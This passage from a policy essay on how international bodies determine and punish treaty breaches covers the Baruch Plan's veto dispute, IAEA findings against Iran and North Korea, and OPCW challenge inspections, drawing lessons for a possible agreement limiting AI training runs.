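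The largest difference between aggression and a breach of an AI agreement is how hard each is to prove. The world can usually see an army cross a border, so the argument is about excuses and who gave the order. From outside, a training run looks much like any other work in a data centre, and the accused state controls the records. Nuremberg's judges had the German archives only because Germany had surrendered. The defendants would differ too, since much AI development takes place in private companies. Pearce, in *Enforcing an AI Moratorium*, recommends the ICC as a source of ideas but concedes that it tries individuals, whereas AI rules would mainly bind corporations.

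Röling's distinction between danger and guilt may be more useful here than it was at Tokyo. A council could order B to switch off the machines for a few weeks because the suspected run is dangerous, even on evidence that would not support a finding of breach. A tribunal could then take the time it needs to decide whether B broke the agreement. If the judges cleared B, it would have lost some computing time, which the other parties could pay for.

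## The Baruch Plan of 1946 and the veto

While the Nuremberg trial was still under way, governments in New York began to discuss how to punish any future making of atomic bombs in violation of a treaty. The UN General Assembly had created an Atomic Energy Commission in January 1946 to find ways to confine atomic energy to peaceful uses. Its members were the eleven states then on the Security Council, plus Canada. On 14 June Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had chosen as the American delegate, proposed an international authority with control over the whole technology. He also wanted penalties that no great power could veto.

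### What Baruch proposed

Most of the plan came from the Acheson-Lilienthal report of March 1946, which was mainly the work of the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. The report's central idea was that inspectors alone could not ensure that a country used its atomic industry only for peaceful purposes, so an international body should run the dangerous parts of the industry itself.

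Baruch kept that idea. In the speech reprinted in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he proposed an International Atomic Development Authority that would own or manage every activity that could lead to a bomb, and would license and inspect other atomic activities. Its staff would have free access to member states. This would have made many breaches easy to prove, because only the Authority could run a plant that made bomb material. Inspectors who found anyone else running one would not have had to establish its purpose.

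The Acheson-Lilienthal report had relied on warning. If a government seized the plants on its soil, the others would know at once and have time to react. Baruch added punishment, and wanted the treaty to fix penalties for five violations:

- possessing or using an atomic bomb illegally
- possessing or separating material fit for a bomb illegally
- seizing a plant or other property that the Authority owned or had licensed
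- wilfully interfering with the Authority's work
- setting up or running a dangerous project without a licence, or against its terms

Baruch said the penalties could be as severe as the parties liked, but should be as immediate and certain as possible. He added that the UN could hold individuals responsible on the principles of Nuremberg. He did not name any penalties or say which body would decide whether a violation had taken place.

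Baruch told the Commission that "there must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements", though he wanted to remove the veto only for atomic energy. His main reason was that a state that seized one of the Authority's plants might, by his estimate, have a bomb within twelve months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret.

The need for speed does not quite justify removing the veto, because a deadline would deal with slow debate, while a veto blocks a decision however much time the Council has. Baruch argued more convincingly elsewhere in the speech that no country would give up a winning weapon without a guarantee of its own safety. The United States was the only country with the bomb, and it offered to stop making more and dispose of its stock once the control system, including punishments, was working.

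### Gromyko's counter-proposal

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied on 19 June with a draft convention. Smith (1946), the American ambassador in Moscow, reported to Washington that it would ban the production and use of atomic weapons and require states to destroy existing ones. The parties would have three months to do so. The draft classed any violation as a serious crime against humanity and gave each party six months to pass laws punishing it severely.

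Both governments therefore wanted to treat violations as international crimes, but they disagreed about who should punish them. In committee, Gromyko continued to argue for national punishment. When the UN secretariat drew up a list of topics in July, he complained that it left out several of his proposals, including punishment by states "as an internal matter", according to the minutes annexed to the UN Atomic Energy Commission's *Report to the Security Council* (1946).

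National law was a weak safeguard against this crime. In 1946 only a government could pay for a bomb, so the state that ordered the work would have had to prosecute its own officials for it. The draft convention also provided no inspectors who could report violations to other states. Gromyko answered that the Security Council could take any necessary enforcement action, which left the veto in place.

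His colleagues mainly complained about who would have to give something up. Ferdinand Eberstadt, Baruch's deputy in the talks, said that many Americans saw the convention as a proposal for almost unilateral disarmament. When Gromyko was told at the same meeting that the American offer was a gift nobody should refuse, he answered that it would be far better to outlaw the gift and destroy it.

Senator Tom Connally, another American delegate, argued that the two plans overlapped because Baruch's also ended in a ban and the disposal of existing bombs, according to a New Zealand parliamentary paper at the National Library of New Zealand. But Gromyko wanted the ban first and left control for later. Baruch's plan put control first, so the Soviet Union would have opened its territory to the Authority while the United States still had its bombs.

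### Who would have decided

In July the Americans addressed part of what Baruch had left unsettled. In their third memorandum, which the UN Atomic Energy Commission printed with its report, they sorted the Authority's decisions by seriousness. The Authority's decisions on administrative matters would be final. A review board might hear challenges to decisions on more serious matters that did not threaten the peace, and the Security Council would enforce the outcome. If a breach did threaten the peace, the Authority would immediately certify it to the Council, the General Assembly and the parties, and the Council would respond.

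Other UN bodies would have had to accept the Authority's findings unless they were clearly wrong or beyond its powers. In practice, the Authority would therefore have decided whether a violation had occurred, and the Council would have chosen the response. The Americans justified this deference by citing the Authority's "essentially non-political character" and the presumably high quality of its staff. But they also planned a governing board, and their outline left its membership and voting rules blank. If governments had filled the board with delegates, the political vote would have moved from the Council to the Authority. The memorandum sets no standard of proof for the Authority's own findings.

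Judges had a smaller role. The treaty could bind the parties to accept the jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice over legal disputes that it defined, and the Authority could ask the court for advisory opinions, but the court's involvement could never delay action by the Council. Herbert Evatt, the Australian foreign minister who chaired the early meetings, put more weight on courts and thought that a treaty with punishments should also give access to an impartial international court.

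The Americans had two ways to avoid the veto without amending the UN Charter. Each permanent member could waive its veto over atomic violations when it signed the treaty. Alternatively, once the Authority had certified a breach, the Security Council could treat its vote as procedural, since the veto does not apply to procedural votes.

A permanent member could break a promise not to use the veto, and the other members would then have had to decide whether to count its vote. Treating the matter as procedural would not reliably have avoided the veto either, because the great powers, including the United States, had declared at San Francisco in 1945 that the veto also applied to deciding whether a matter was procedural. Gromyko relied on that declaration in the Security Council in June 1946, in a dispute over Franco's Spain.

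Evatt preferred to keep the Council out of ordinary enforcement. A separate treaty would give the Authority its own sanctions, starting with mild ones such as suspending a licence, and the Council would keep its existing powers over threats to the peace. Gromyko rejected this too, calling the division of sanctions between two bodies impracticable and saying that he could not accept an autonomous agency under any circumstances.

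### The report of December 1946

The Commission's first report contains less detail on enforcement than the July memorandum. The Commission recommended that the treaty specify how to determine violations, which of them would be international crimes, and what measures to take against the persons and nations responsible. It did not adopt Baruch's list of five violations or any other list.

The Commission also did not choose between a court and a political body. It wanted the "judicial or other processes" for determining violations and punishments to be "swift and certain", but set no time limit. The Authority would report serious violations at once to the parties, the General Assembly and the Security Council. As in the American memorandum, the Authority's report would start the process, but the Commission did not repeat the memorandum's requirement that other bodies accept the Authority's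 findings.

The Commission's most definite recommendation was that, once the parties had agreed on the crimes and the penalties, no wilful violator should have any legal right, "by 'veto' or otherwise", to escape the consequences. A separate clause barred governments from using a veto to obstruct inspection. The Commission added that a violation might be grave enough to give rise to the right of self-defence under Article 51 of the Charter.

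Nobody had written down what the punishment in the Baruch Plan would be, although people often describe it as automatic. The Commission proposed to remove the veto from a decision without settling who would make it, what standard of proof would apply or what the penalty would be, so a government reading the report could not tell what it would be submitting to.

### Why the veto became the breaking point

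Gromyko argued that a new treaty could not legally transfer the Security Council's powers to another body, which was much the same as the Charter argument over aggression. He said there would be no veto problem if the convention followed the Charter. A resolution that the General Assembly passed unanimously on 14 December gave him some support by placing the future system of arms control "within the framework of the Security Council". But it also let the system's special organs take their powers from a separate treaty, which fitted Evatt's reading better.

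The Soviet Union also had a simpler, political reason to keep the veto. It could count on only one other vote in the Commission, Poland's, and was in a similar minority across the UN. Without the veto, a majority friendly to the United States could have declared the Soviet Union guilty of an international crime and voted to punish it. The rule was the same for all five permanent members, but only the Soviet Union expected to be regularly outvoted. Evatt replied that states with uranium would not hand it over under a system that exempted anyone, and that the real issue was whether there would be a law that bound everybody.

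Baruch pressed for a decision before the year's end, when several members would leave the Commission. He had submitted his text on 5 December, and Gromyko sent it to Moscow on the 16th (*Telegram, Gromyko to Cde. Dekanozov*, 1946). Four days later the Commission approved its principles, and the Soviet delegate took no part in the later discussion of the draft. Even so, the drafting committee could not agree on the words "by veto or otherwise", so some of the doubts must have come from other delegations. The final report kept the words. The Commission adopted it on 30 December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, according to a newspaper report in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*.

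Poland had argued that there was no point in adopting any report until the permanent members agreed on the principles. The report's own terms partly supported this argument, since the system would start only when the states necessary for its success had ratified the treaty. The Soviet Union was plainly one of those states, so it could block the abolition of the veto by refusing to ratify.

### Can a voting rule bind a great power?

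Time's *International Faces to the Sun* reported that delegates praised Baruch's speech in public but called the veto clause "unrealistic" in private. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, explained one objection in a July letter to the president. He argued that the veto no longer mattered once states had signed a treaty, because if one of them broke it, the others could take whatever action they thought necessary, including war, regardless of any vote. Punishing the violator would be dangerous even if a vote had approved it.

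Dean Acheson, who had overseen the March report, argued in his memoirs that only the United States could have punished the Soviet Union. He thought Moscow would therefore see the clause as an attempt to turn the UN into an alliance supporting an American threat of war.

The objection is correct in the extreme case. If a great power had expelled the inspectors and begun to build bombs, a majority vote would not have stopped it, and the states that voted to punish it would have had to decide whether to fight. The Commission came close to admitting this when it mentioned self-defence, which needs no vote.

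But most violations would have been less extreme. A state might have run one unlicensed plant or kept inspectors out of a building, and the Authority could have withdrawn licences or stopped fuel deliveries long before war was considered. The violator might also have been a small ally of a great power. Other states could have embargoed it without fighting its protector, unless the protector had vetoed the embargo in the Council.

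The veto also affected whether a forceful response would be legal. Article 51 allows self-defence only "if an armed attack occurs", and building a bomb is not obviously an attack, though Wallace wrote as if the other parties would be free to go to war over any violation. The Americans saw this problem and proposed that the treaty define armed attack to include certain preparations for using atomic weapons. Without such a definition, a veto would have left the other parties to choose between doing nothing and acting on doubtful legal grounds.

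If the objection were right that the clause made no difference to a great power, the Soviet Union would have lost nothing by accepting it. Gromyko resisted because a formal finding of guilt has some value even when nobody can enforce it. Such a finding can bring hesitant states into an embargo and make a war against the violator lawful. The voting rule could have settled whether the Soviet Union was in breach, even though it could not have forced the country to comply.

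### Did the enforcement clause sink the plan?

Historians generally see the veto as one obstacle among several. Barton Bernstein argued in 1974 that neither side would take the risks the other required for an agreement. The documents in the University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, followed the talks closely. According to the collection's introduction, however, they did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or even desirable. The historian David Holloway has described how Stalin made a Soviet bomb an urgent state project in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented his plan.

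Later Soviet moves support this view. In early December 1946 Molotov told the General Assembly's political committee that the veto would not apply to the daily work of control commissions, which removed much of the dispute over inspection. In June 1947 Gromyko proposed an international commission that would periodically inspect atomic plants and recommend to the Security Council action against violators. Baruch had resigned by then, and the two sides still could not agree. They argued mostly about whether an international body should own the plants and whether the ban or the controls should come first.

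The veto clause probably kept the Americans from winning a broader vote in December 1946, and it gave the Soviet Union a respectable legal reason to refuse the plan. Without the clause, the two governments would still have distrusted each other and disagreed over the order of steps. The Commission reported in May 1948 that it had reached an impasse. The next month, nine of the Security Council's eleven members voted to approve the main findings and recommendations in its reports, but the Soviet Union vetoed the resolution.

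## The IAEA Board of Governors and Iran

In 1957, eleven years after Baruch's speech, governments founded the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), with far smaller powers than he had proposed. The agency, based in Vienna, inspects its member states' reactors and uranium plants but does not own any. If its inspectors report a problem, a board of states votes on whether there has been a breach, and the Security Council may then respond. This is the most used model in arms control. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) points out that the chemical weapons organisation copied it. Several draft AI agreements also borrow from it.

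Most of the inspections rest on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968. The treaty recognises five states as nuclear powers, the same five that hold the Security Council veto. Every other party must sign a safeguards agreement with the IAEA, declare its nuclear material and let inspectors check that none of it has gone into weapons.

### The steps in Article XII.C

Article XII.C of the IAEA's Statute sets out what happens when a state breaks its safeguards obligations:

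1. The inspectors report any non-compliance to the Director General, who heads the staff.
2. The Director General passes the report to the Board of Governors.
3. The Board calls on the state to remedy at once any non-compliance "which it finds to have occurred".
4. The Board reports the non-compliance to all members, the Security Council and the General Assembly.
5. If the state does not put things right within a reasonable time, the Board may cut off the Agency's assistance and ask for material and equipment back. The members may also suspend a persistent violator by a two-thirds vote.

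The first four steps are duties, since the Statute uses "shall" for each. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Noncompliance Reporting and the Iran Case* therefore describes the process as automatic in theory. In practice the Board has a lot of discretion at the third step, because the Statute never defines non-compliance. *Safeguards Non-Compliance and the Utility of Arbitration under Safeguards Agreements* (Fisher and Mayhew, 2023) adds that people have argued since the early days over whether the Director General may withhold an inspector's report.

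The Board has 35 member states and decides most questions by a simple majority of those voting, with no vetoes. The outgoing Board gives some seats to the states most advanced in nuclear technology, so the leading nuclear powers always have a seat. The full membership elects the other 22. The Statute does not stop a Board member from voting in its own case.

A state that disagrees with a finding has almost no way to take it to judges. The standard safeguards agreement (INFCIRC/153) provides for binding arbitration by a three-member tribunal, but paragraph 22 excludes the Board's findings about diversion, meaning the use of safeguarded material for weapons. According to Fisher and Mayhew, the states that negotiated the text did not want arbitrators to weaken the Agency's power to judge non-compliance. No party to a safeguards agreement has ever used the arbitration clause, even for other disputes.

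### Doubt counts against the inspected state

Under paragraph 19 of the same agreement, the Board may also report a state to the Security Council if it finds, from the Director General's information, that the Agency is "not able to verify" that all safeguarded material has stayed out of weapons. The Board must first consider how much assurance the inspections have provided and give the state every reasonable opportunity to reassure it.

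This nearly reverses the usual burden of proof. If some uranium were missing and the inspectors put the chance that it went into a weapon at 10 per cent, an accuser with that evidence would lose even under the civil standard. The Board could still act under paragraph 19, because the Agency couldn't rule out diversion.

There is a good case for not requiring the Agency to prove diversion. The inspected state controls the records and access to its sites, so requiring proof would most protect the states that hid diversion best. The state has also agreed to this rule in advance, and it can usually end the doubt by giving inspectors access.

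Paragraph 19 applies regardless of who caused the doubt, so a state that bombs another's nuclear plants can create uncertainty that then counts against the state it bombed. Fisher and Mayhew noted in 2023 that the Agency would probably be unable to verify anything in an active war zone, and concluded that the paragraph's formula was too broad to define non-compliance. Iran has since become an example of this problem.

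The rule also depends on having something to measure. Inspectors can weigh and sample uranium, and the Agency treats about 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as enough for a bomb. An AI agreement could adopt the same wording and ask whether inspectors could verify that no training run had crossed the threshold. But if their methods were too weak to verify this for anyone, the test would be met even for honest parties, and the council would in effect be choosing whom to accuse.

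### Iran's first case, 2002 to 2015

The Board has twice found Iran in non-compliance, twenty years apart. The votes in this timeline are for, against and abstaining.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 2002 | An Iranian opposition group reveals nuclear sites at Natanz and Arak |
| November 2003 | The Director General reports that Iran has breached its safeguards agreement |
| 24 September 2005 | The Board finds non-compliance (22–1–12) |
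| 4 February 2006 | The Board reports Iran to the Security Council (27–3–5) |
| 23 December 2006 | The Council imposes its first sanctions on Iran |
| July 2015 | Iran and six powers sign a nuclear deal, which later lifts the UN sanctions |
| May 2018 | The United States leaves the deal |
| 12 June 2025 | The Board finds non-compliance again (19–3–11) |
| 13 June 2025 | Israel begins bombing Iranian nuclear sites |
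| 28 September 2025 | UN sanctions return |
| 10 June 2026 | The Board demands information and access (21–3–10) |
| 9 September 2026 | The Board reports Iran to the Council again (23–3–8) |

The revelations of 2002 did not prove a breach, because the rules Iran then followed required it to declare a new plant only six months before bringing in nuclear material. Over the following year, inspectors found that Iran had breached its obligations by importing uranium, enriching small amounts and separating some plutonium without declaring any of it. In his November 2003 report, the Director General, Mohamed ElBaradei, listed these failures but wrote that he had so far seen no evidence of a link to a weapons programme.

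The inspectors had established Iran's breaches in about fifteen months, but the Board waited another 22 months before it used the word "non-compliance". Britain, France and Germany were negotiating with Iran, which had suspended its enrichment work, and they did not want to send the case to the UN Security Council. In August 2005 Iran restarted a uranium conversion plant. Its safeguards agreement allowed this, but the talks collapsed and the Board made its finding the next month. The resolution, which the Arms Control Association quotes, based the finding on Iran's "many failures and breaches" and referred to the 2003 report for details.

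In July 2006, the Security Council first demanded that Iran stop enriching uranium. Iran refused, and sanctions followed. By 2010 the Council had passed six resolutions on Iran's nuclear programme, according to the Congressional Research Service (2019).

Inspectors went on asking whether Iran had ever worked on a bomb. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2019), the Agency did not give its "final assessment" until December 2015. It concluded that Iran had run a coordinated effort relevant to a nuclear weapon until the end of 2003, and that there were no credible signs of such work after 2009. A tribunal that required proof of a weapons purpose might have waited for that assessment, which came ten years after the Board acted and twelve years after the main effort ended.

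### What the Board found in June 2025

After the United States left the 2015 deal, Iran enriched far more uranium than the deal allowed. The IAEA estimated that by 13 June 2025 Iran held 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60 per cent. If enriched further, that would be enough for about ten weapons, according to JNS's *IAEA board passes resolution demanding Iran nuclear reporting*.

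However, the finding of 12 June concerned Iran's failure to explain uranium traces at undeclared sites, not that stockpile, according to The Express Tribune's *IAEA reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). The Board held that since 2019 Iran had not given the Agency full and timely cooperation over undeclared material and activities at several places, according to News' *IAEA board passes resolution demanding information on Irans uranium stocks* (2026). The Board added that the Agency's inability to confirm that the programme was purely peaceful raised questions for the Security Council.

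Two weeks earlier Rafael Grossi, the current Director General, had reported that the sites belonged to a secret programme that ran until the early 2000s. He had no credible indications that a similar programme was continuing. The Board was therefore condemning Iran for withholding answers about old work. It did not find that Iran had diverted uranium or was building a bomb. It also did not rule on whether Iran had breached the NPT itself, since the Agency's authority covers the safeguards agreement. *Does Noncompliance with a CSA Per Se Constitute Breach of the NPT?* (Arms Control Law, 2013) draws this distinction.

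Israel attacked the next day, and the United States joined in on 22 June. Benjamin Netanyahu, the Israeli prime minister, justified the attack by saying that Iran had begun turning its enriched uranium into weapons. Grossi's report did not support that claim, and during the war he said he had no proof of a systematic effort to build a nuclear weapon. The Board could not have authorised an attack in any case, because the strongest measures in Article XII.C are the loss of assistance and of membership rights.

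Tehran Times' *IAEA board passes anti-Iran resolution despite objections* reports that Abbas Araghchi, the Iranian foreign minister, has suggested that the resolution gave the attackers political cover. The dates alone don't show that the vote caused the war, and Netanyahu said afterwards that he had ordered the preparations in November 2024. Araghchi's narrower claim is more plausible, because many people who heard "non-compliance" one day and news of an attack the next probably assumed that the inspectors had found a bomb programme.

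The attack also interrupted inspections. Iran had declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June, and inspectors were due to visit it the next day. They never did, and the Agency still does not know exactly where the plant is, according to Libnanews' *Iran: IAEA calls for return of inspections* (2026).

### Sanctions that nobody could veto

UN sanctions on Iran returned in September 2025 through a procedure called snapback, which bypassed the Board. The Security Council had included it in Resolution 2231, which endorsed the 2015 deal. Any state still in the deal could notify the Council that Iran was seriously failing to keep its promises. The sanctions would then return unless the Council passed a resolution within thirty days to keep them off. Any permanent member could veto that resolution, so a single permanent member that was still in the deal could bring the sanctions back.

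Britain, France and Germany sent the notice on 28 August 2025. On 19 September, only four of the Council's fifteen members voted to continue the sanctions relief. The sanctions returned nine days later.

Snapback goes further than the Kampala rule, under which a prosecution can proceed unless the Council stops it. It prevented a veto from protecting the accused state, but it let the three accusing governments start the process without proving a violation to an independent body. *Exposing nuclear non-compliance*, by the IAEA's former head of safeguards, Pierre Goldschmidt, proposes a more balanced approach, in which the Council would adopt general resolutions in advance that apply to any state the Agency finds in non-compliance. An AI agreement could combine the two by letting a finding by inspectors or judges, rather than an accusation, trigger penalties that only a vote could stop.

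Reversing the veto did not ensure that the decision was carried out. The sanctions formally remain for states that accept them, but Russia and China, two of the largest economies able to trade with Iran, deny that the sanctions are back in force and say that Resolution 2231 expired on 18 October 2025. On 17 September 2026 they vetoed a new mandate for the experts who monitor the sanctions, which eleven members had supported, according to Anadolu Agency's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026). The General Assembly debated that veto two weeks later but has no power to overturn it, according to Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026).

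### A second referral during a war

The IAEA withdrew its inspectors from Iran by the end of June 2025 for their safety. They have since visited some undamaged sites, but Iran has not let them into the bombed ones. According to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026), they inspected only the Bushehr power plant in the quarter before the Board's November 2026 meeting.

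A new war has made it harder for inspectors to return. Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) reports that the war began on 28 February 2026 and has also involved hits on nuclear facilities. The Times of Israel's *US, European powers press Iran to end ‘stonewalling’ on nuclear site inspections* says there have been no major strikes on nuclear sites since 2025. Both may be right if the damage in the new war was small.

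Iran first argued that safe access was impossible. Grossi said on 18 November in Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي: لا نعرف أين مواد إيران النووية* (2026) that it now ties inspections to a wider political deal. Kazem Gharibabadi, a deputy foreign minister, told Iranian television that there would be no access until the war had ended for good, and suspected that the inspectors would assess how well American weapons had worked. The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026) reports that Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's nuclear organisation, said on 29 November that the Agency could not demand inspections while refusing to condemn the strikes.

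In nearly the wording of paragraph 19, Grossi told the Board that without information and access he would not be able to conclude that Iran's declared material had stayed in peaceful use. The attackers and Iran share responsibility for this doubt, because the attacks drove the inspectors out and Iran has not let them return. But Murphy quotes a joint Western statement that, according to Grossi, no technical obstacle now prevents a visit. Iran's share of the blame grows the longer that remains true.

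The Board did not report the 2025 finding to the Security Council until 9 September 2026, although the Statute requires such a report. The Statute sets no deadline, and the Board treated the finding and the report as separate decisions. Russia, China and Niger voted against the referral. Russia and China said in a joint statement with Iran that it lacked a legal basis and risked "politicizing what should fundamentally remain a technical matter", according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026).

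The Council took up the report on 27 October. Russia and China voted against putting it on the agenda but lost eleven to two (News, *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant IAEA access*, 2026). They could not veto the agenda item because the vote was procedural, but they could still veto sanctions. By late November, no new measure had followed.

### North Korea and the time between steps

Of the IAEA's hard cases, North Korea's moved the fastest. Inspections in 1992 showed that the country had probably separated more plutonium than it had declared. On 9 February 1993 the Director General asked for a special inspection of two undeclared sites, where he expected to find nuclear waste that would show whether it had. North Korea refused, and on 12 March it announced it would leave the NPT. On 1 April the Board found it in non-compliance by 28 votes to 2, with 4 abstentions, and also found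 under paragraph 19 that the Agency could not verify that no nuclear material had been diverted.

| Case | First evidence to finding | Finding to decision to report | Report to first new UN sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea, 1992 | Less than a year | Same day | 13 years |
| Iran, 2002 | 37 months | 4 months | 10 months |
| Iran, 2019 | About 6 years | 15 months | None by late November 2026 |

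The Board made its finding only 51 days after the request for a special inspection. It could move this fast because North Korea's refusal to show the two sites was enough for a finding, and the Board did not have to establish what was there. An AI agreement that treated a refused inspection the same way could skip the slowest part of the fact-finding, though 51 days is still more than three times the length of B's two-week run.

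The Security Council was slow to act on the quick finding against North Korea. In May 1993 it asked North Korea to cooperate and to reconsider leaving the treaty, with China abstaining. It first imposed sanctions over the nuclear programme in 2006, after North Korea tested a bomb. Fisher and Mayhew report that the Agency has not invoked its right to a special inspection since 1993, which they attribute to the tool having become so political. The chemical weapons treaty's challenge inspections have a similar problem.

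### Do the votes follow alliances?

The record gives the critics a good deal of support. In February 2006 Russia and China voted with the United States to report Iran to the Security Council. In September 2026 they voted against reporting it, although Iran was refusing inspectors access to a stock of nearly weapons-grade uranium. Even allowing for their objection to the attacks, changes in their relations with Washington and Tehran probably explain the shift better than any weakening of the case for a report.

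In 2004 the Board also had to judge an American ally, South Korea, which admitted that its scientists had secretly enriched uranium and separated plutonium. The Board expressed serious concern but made no finding of non-compliance. The amounts were tiny and South Korea cooperated, and Fisher and Mayhew give similar reasons for leniency in such cases. Still, Iran could fairly say that the Board had never defined how small or how well explained an undeclared experiment has to be to avoid a finding of non-compliance.

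Defenders of the Board reply that it can act only on what the inspectors report. The Statute forbids the staff to take instructions from governments, and the 2025 finding rested partly on samples the inspectors took themselves. Some evidence also suggests that the inspectors' reports sway undecided states. The same 35 states held seats on the Board from June to September 2026. Iran continued to refuse access over the summer, and the Director General reported this on 1 September. The resolution that followed received two more votes in favour and two fewer abstentions than in June, though lobbying could also explain such a small shift.

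The inspectors' reports seem to make it hard for a majority of the Board to condemn a state they have cleared. In 2025 the Western drafters did not try to claim that Iran was building a bomb. But a majority does not have to condemn a state when the inspectors have documented a breach, as Iran's case between 2003 and 2005 shows. The system therefore protects an innocent state better than it protects the neighbours of a guilty state with enough allies on the Board.

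The Board has never had to judge a great power. It has reported six states to the Security Council: Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Syria and Iran. The five recognised nuclear powers accept inspections only at sites they volunteer, so they vote on other states' compliance without running the same risk. In an AI agreement, the states most likely to be accused would also have the strongest claim to any seats reserved for the states most advanced in AI. The drafters should at least bar an accused state from voting on its own case.

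## The chemical weapons organisation and Syria

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, bans states from making, keeping or using chemical weapons. Its 193 parties belong to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. As at the IAEA, inspectors report and governments vote. But any party to the Convention can demand an inspection anywhere in another party's territory, and since 2018 the OPCW's staff have also had the power to name whoever carried out a chemical attack in Syria.

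### Who votes, and on what

All members sit in the Conference of the States Parties, which meets once a year and in special sessions. It elects an Executive Council of 41 states for two-year terms. A Director-General heads the Technical Secretariat, which employs the inspectors. No state has a veto or a permanent seat. Russia failed to win re-election to the Council in November 2023, which could not have happened on the IAEA Board.

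The two political bodies count votes differently, according to the Convention text published by the OPCW. The Council needs two thirds of all its members, or 28 votes, so an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. The Conference first tries for consensus. If there is still none after a 24-hour pause, it needs only two thirds of the members present and voting, and abstentions do not count.

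The Convention never plainly states who decides that a party has broken it. Trapp (2019), a chemist who advised the negotiators and later worked for the Secretariat, writes in *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* that some negotiators wanted each state to judge for itself, while others expected the Council to decide. Trapp infers from the voting rules that the Council has this power.

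### The procedure that AI drafters have copied

The steps from a first doubt to an inspection are in Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*.

| Step | Time limit |
|---|---|
| A state asks another directly to clear up a doubt | Answer within 10 days |
| A state asks through the Council | Council forwards the request within 24 hours; answer within 10 days |
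| The answer is inadequate | None; Secretariat experts may study the data, and the accuser can call a special session of the Council |
| The doubt remains after 60 days, or is urgent | A special session of the Conference, normally within 30 days if a third of the members support it |
| A state requests a challenge inspection | Inspectors give at least 12 hours' notice of their arrival |

A state can request a challenge inspection without taking any of the earlier steps. It sends its evidence to the Council and the Director-General. The Council then has 12 hours to stop the inspection, and can do so only if three quarters of its members, 31 out of 41, consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the Convention. Neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. The inspection therefore goes ahead if eleven members do nothing. Snapback against Iran also relied on inaction, but a false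 accusation does much less damage here because it leads only to a visit rather than to sanctions.

The accused state may protect secrets that have nothing to do with chemical weapons, but it must make every reasonable effort to show that it complies. Under an annex to the Convention, it must let the inspectors into the site within 108 hours of their arrival, and they then have 84 hours there unless it agrees to more. With the minimum notice, that adds up to eight and a half days. The final report may take another thirty days. If A asked for such an inspection on the first day of B's two-week run, the inspectors could be inside the building before the run ended, but the Council would not read their final report until after it.

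The Council then considers whether a breach has occurred and whether the accuser abused its right to ask. If the accuser did abuse that right, the Council may make it pay some of the costs.

Article XII of the Chemical Weapons Convention sets out how members can respond to a breach. If the Executive Council asks a state to fix a compliance problem and the state misses the deadline, the Conference may suspend some of its rights under the Convention. If a breach could seriously damage the Convention's purpose, the Conference may recommend collective measures, such as export controls, but members don't have to adopt them. The Conference must bring particularly grave cases to the UN General Assembly and the Security Council, where any permanent member can veto action. The Conference cannot expel a member, so a violator remains bound by the Convention unless it withdraws, which takes 90 days'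 notice.

Courts have a minor role. Under Article XIV, parties to a dispute may take it to the ICJ, but only if both agree. The Council or the Conference may also ask the court for an advisory opinion if the General Assembly authorises it. Nothing in the article affects the inspection procedure or the sanctions, so an accused state cannot delay either by starting a legal dispute.

MIRI's drafters took their dispute procedure from these three articles but shortened the ten-day period for clarification, according to *Article XI Dispute Resolution*, on the website If Anyone Builds It. Article XII of the Convention gives the power to recommend sanctions to the Conference, where every member has a vote, but the drafters attribute it to the Executive Council in their notes.

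### Why nobody asks for a challenge inspection

Trapp wrote in 2019 that no party had ever requested a challenge inspection, and no request had become public by November 2026, even though states have often accused others of violations. In the Convention's early years the United States repeatedly accused Iran of violating it but never asked for an inspection. After someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a nerve agent in 2020, Al-Bab (2020) mentioned a challenge inspection in Russia as a possible outcome. Instead, 45 states sent Russia written questions a year later, and Russia replied with questions of its own. Ukraine accuses Russian forces of using riot-control gas at the front, which the Convention forbids, and has asked the Secretariat for technical help rather than an inspection of Russia.

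The Council's power to stop an inspection is probably not what deters states from requesting one. When the Council adopted a plan for disarming Syria in September 2013, it told the Secretariat to inspect any site that a member named, unless the Director-General thought the visit unwarranted or the states settled the matter among themselves. The Council could not block these visits, but Trapp reports that no member requested one either.

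The risks to the accusing state are a better explanation. It has to hand over evidence, which may reveal how its intelligence services work. If the accused state uses the 108 hours to clear out the site, the inspectors may find nothing, and a guilty government will cite their report in its defence for years. The accused state can also demand an inspection in return. Trapp writes that members feared the political risks in the Syrian case and worried that a failed inspection would damage the procedure itself. The IAEA's special inspections have gone unused since 1993 for similar reasons.

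Challenge inspections may still deter some violations, but nobody can measure that. An AI agreement could let its secretariat choose some undeclared sites to inspect, or draw them by lot, so that no government has to accuse another. Governments with large military data centres would resist this, because they could no longer rely on their rivals' reluctance to accuse them to avoid inspection.

### Syria, 2013 to 2017

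Syria had not joined the Convention when rockets filled with sarin, a nerve agent, hit the Ghouta suburbs of Damascus on 21 August 2013. The United States threatened air strikes, then agreed with Russia on a plan for Syria to give up its chemical weapons. Syria acceded on 14 September and became a party a month later. The Security Council made the plan binding in Resolution 2118. Within about a year, a joint UN-OPCW mission had eliminated Syria's declared stockpile.

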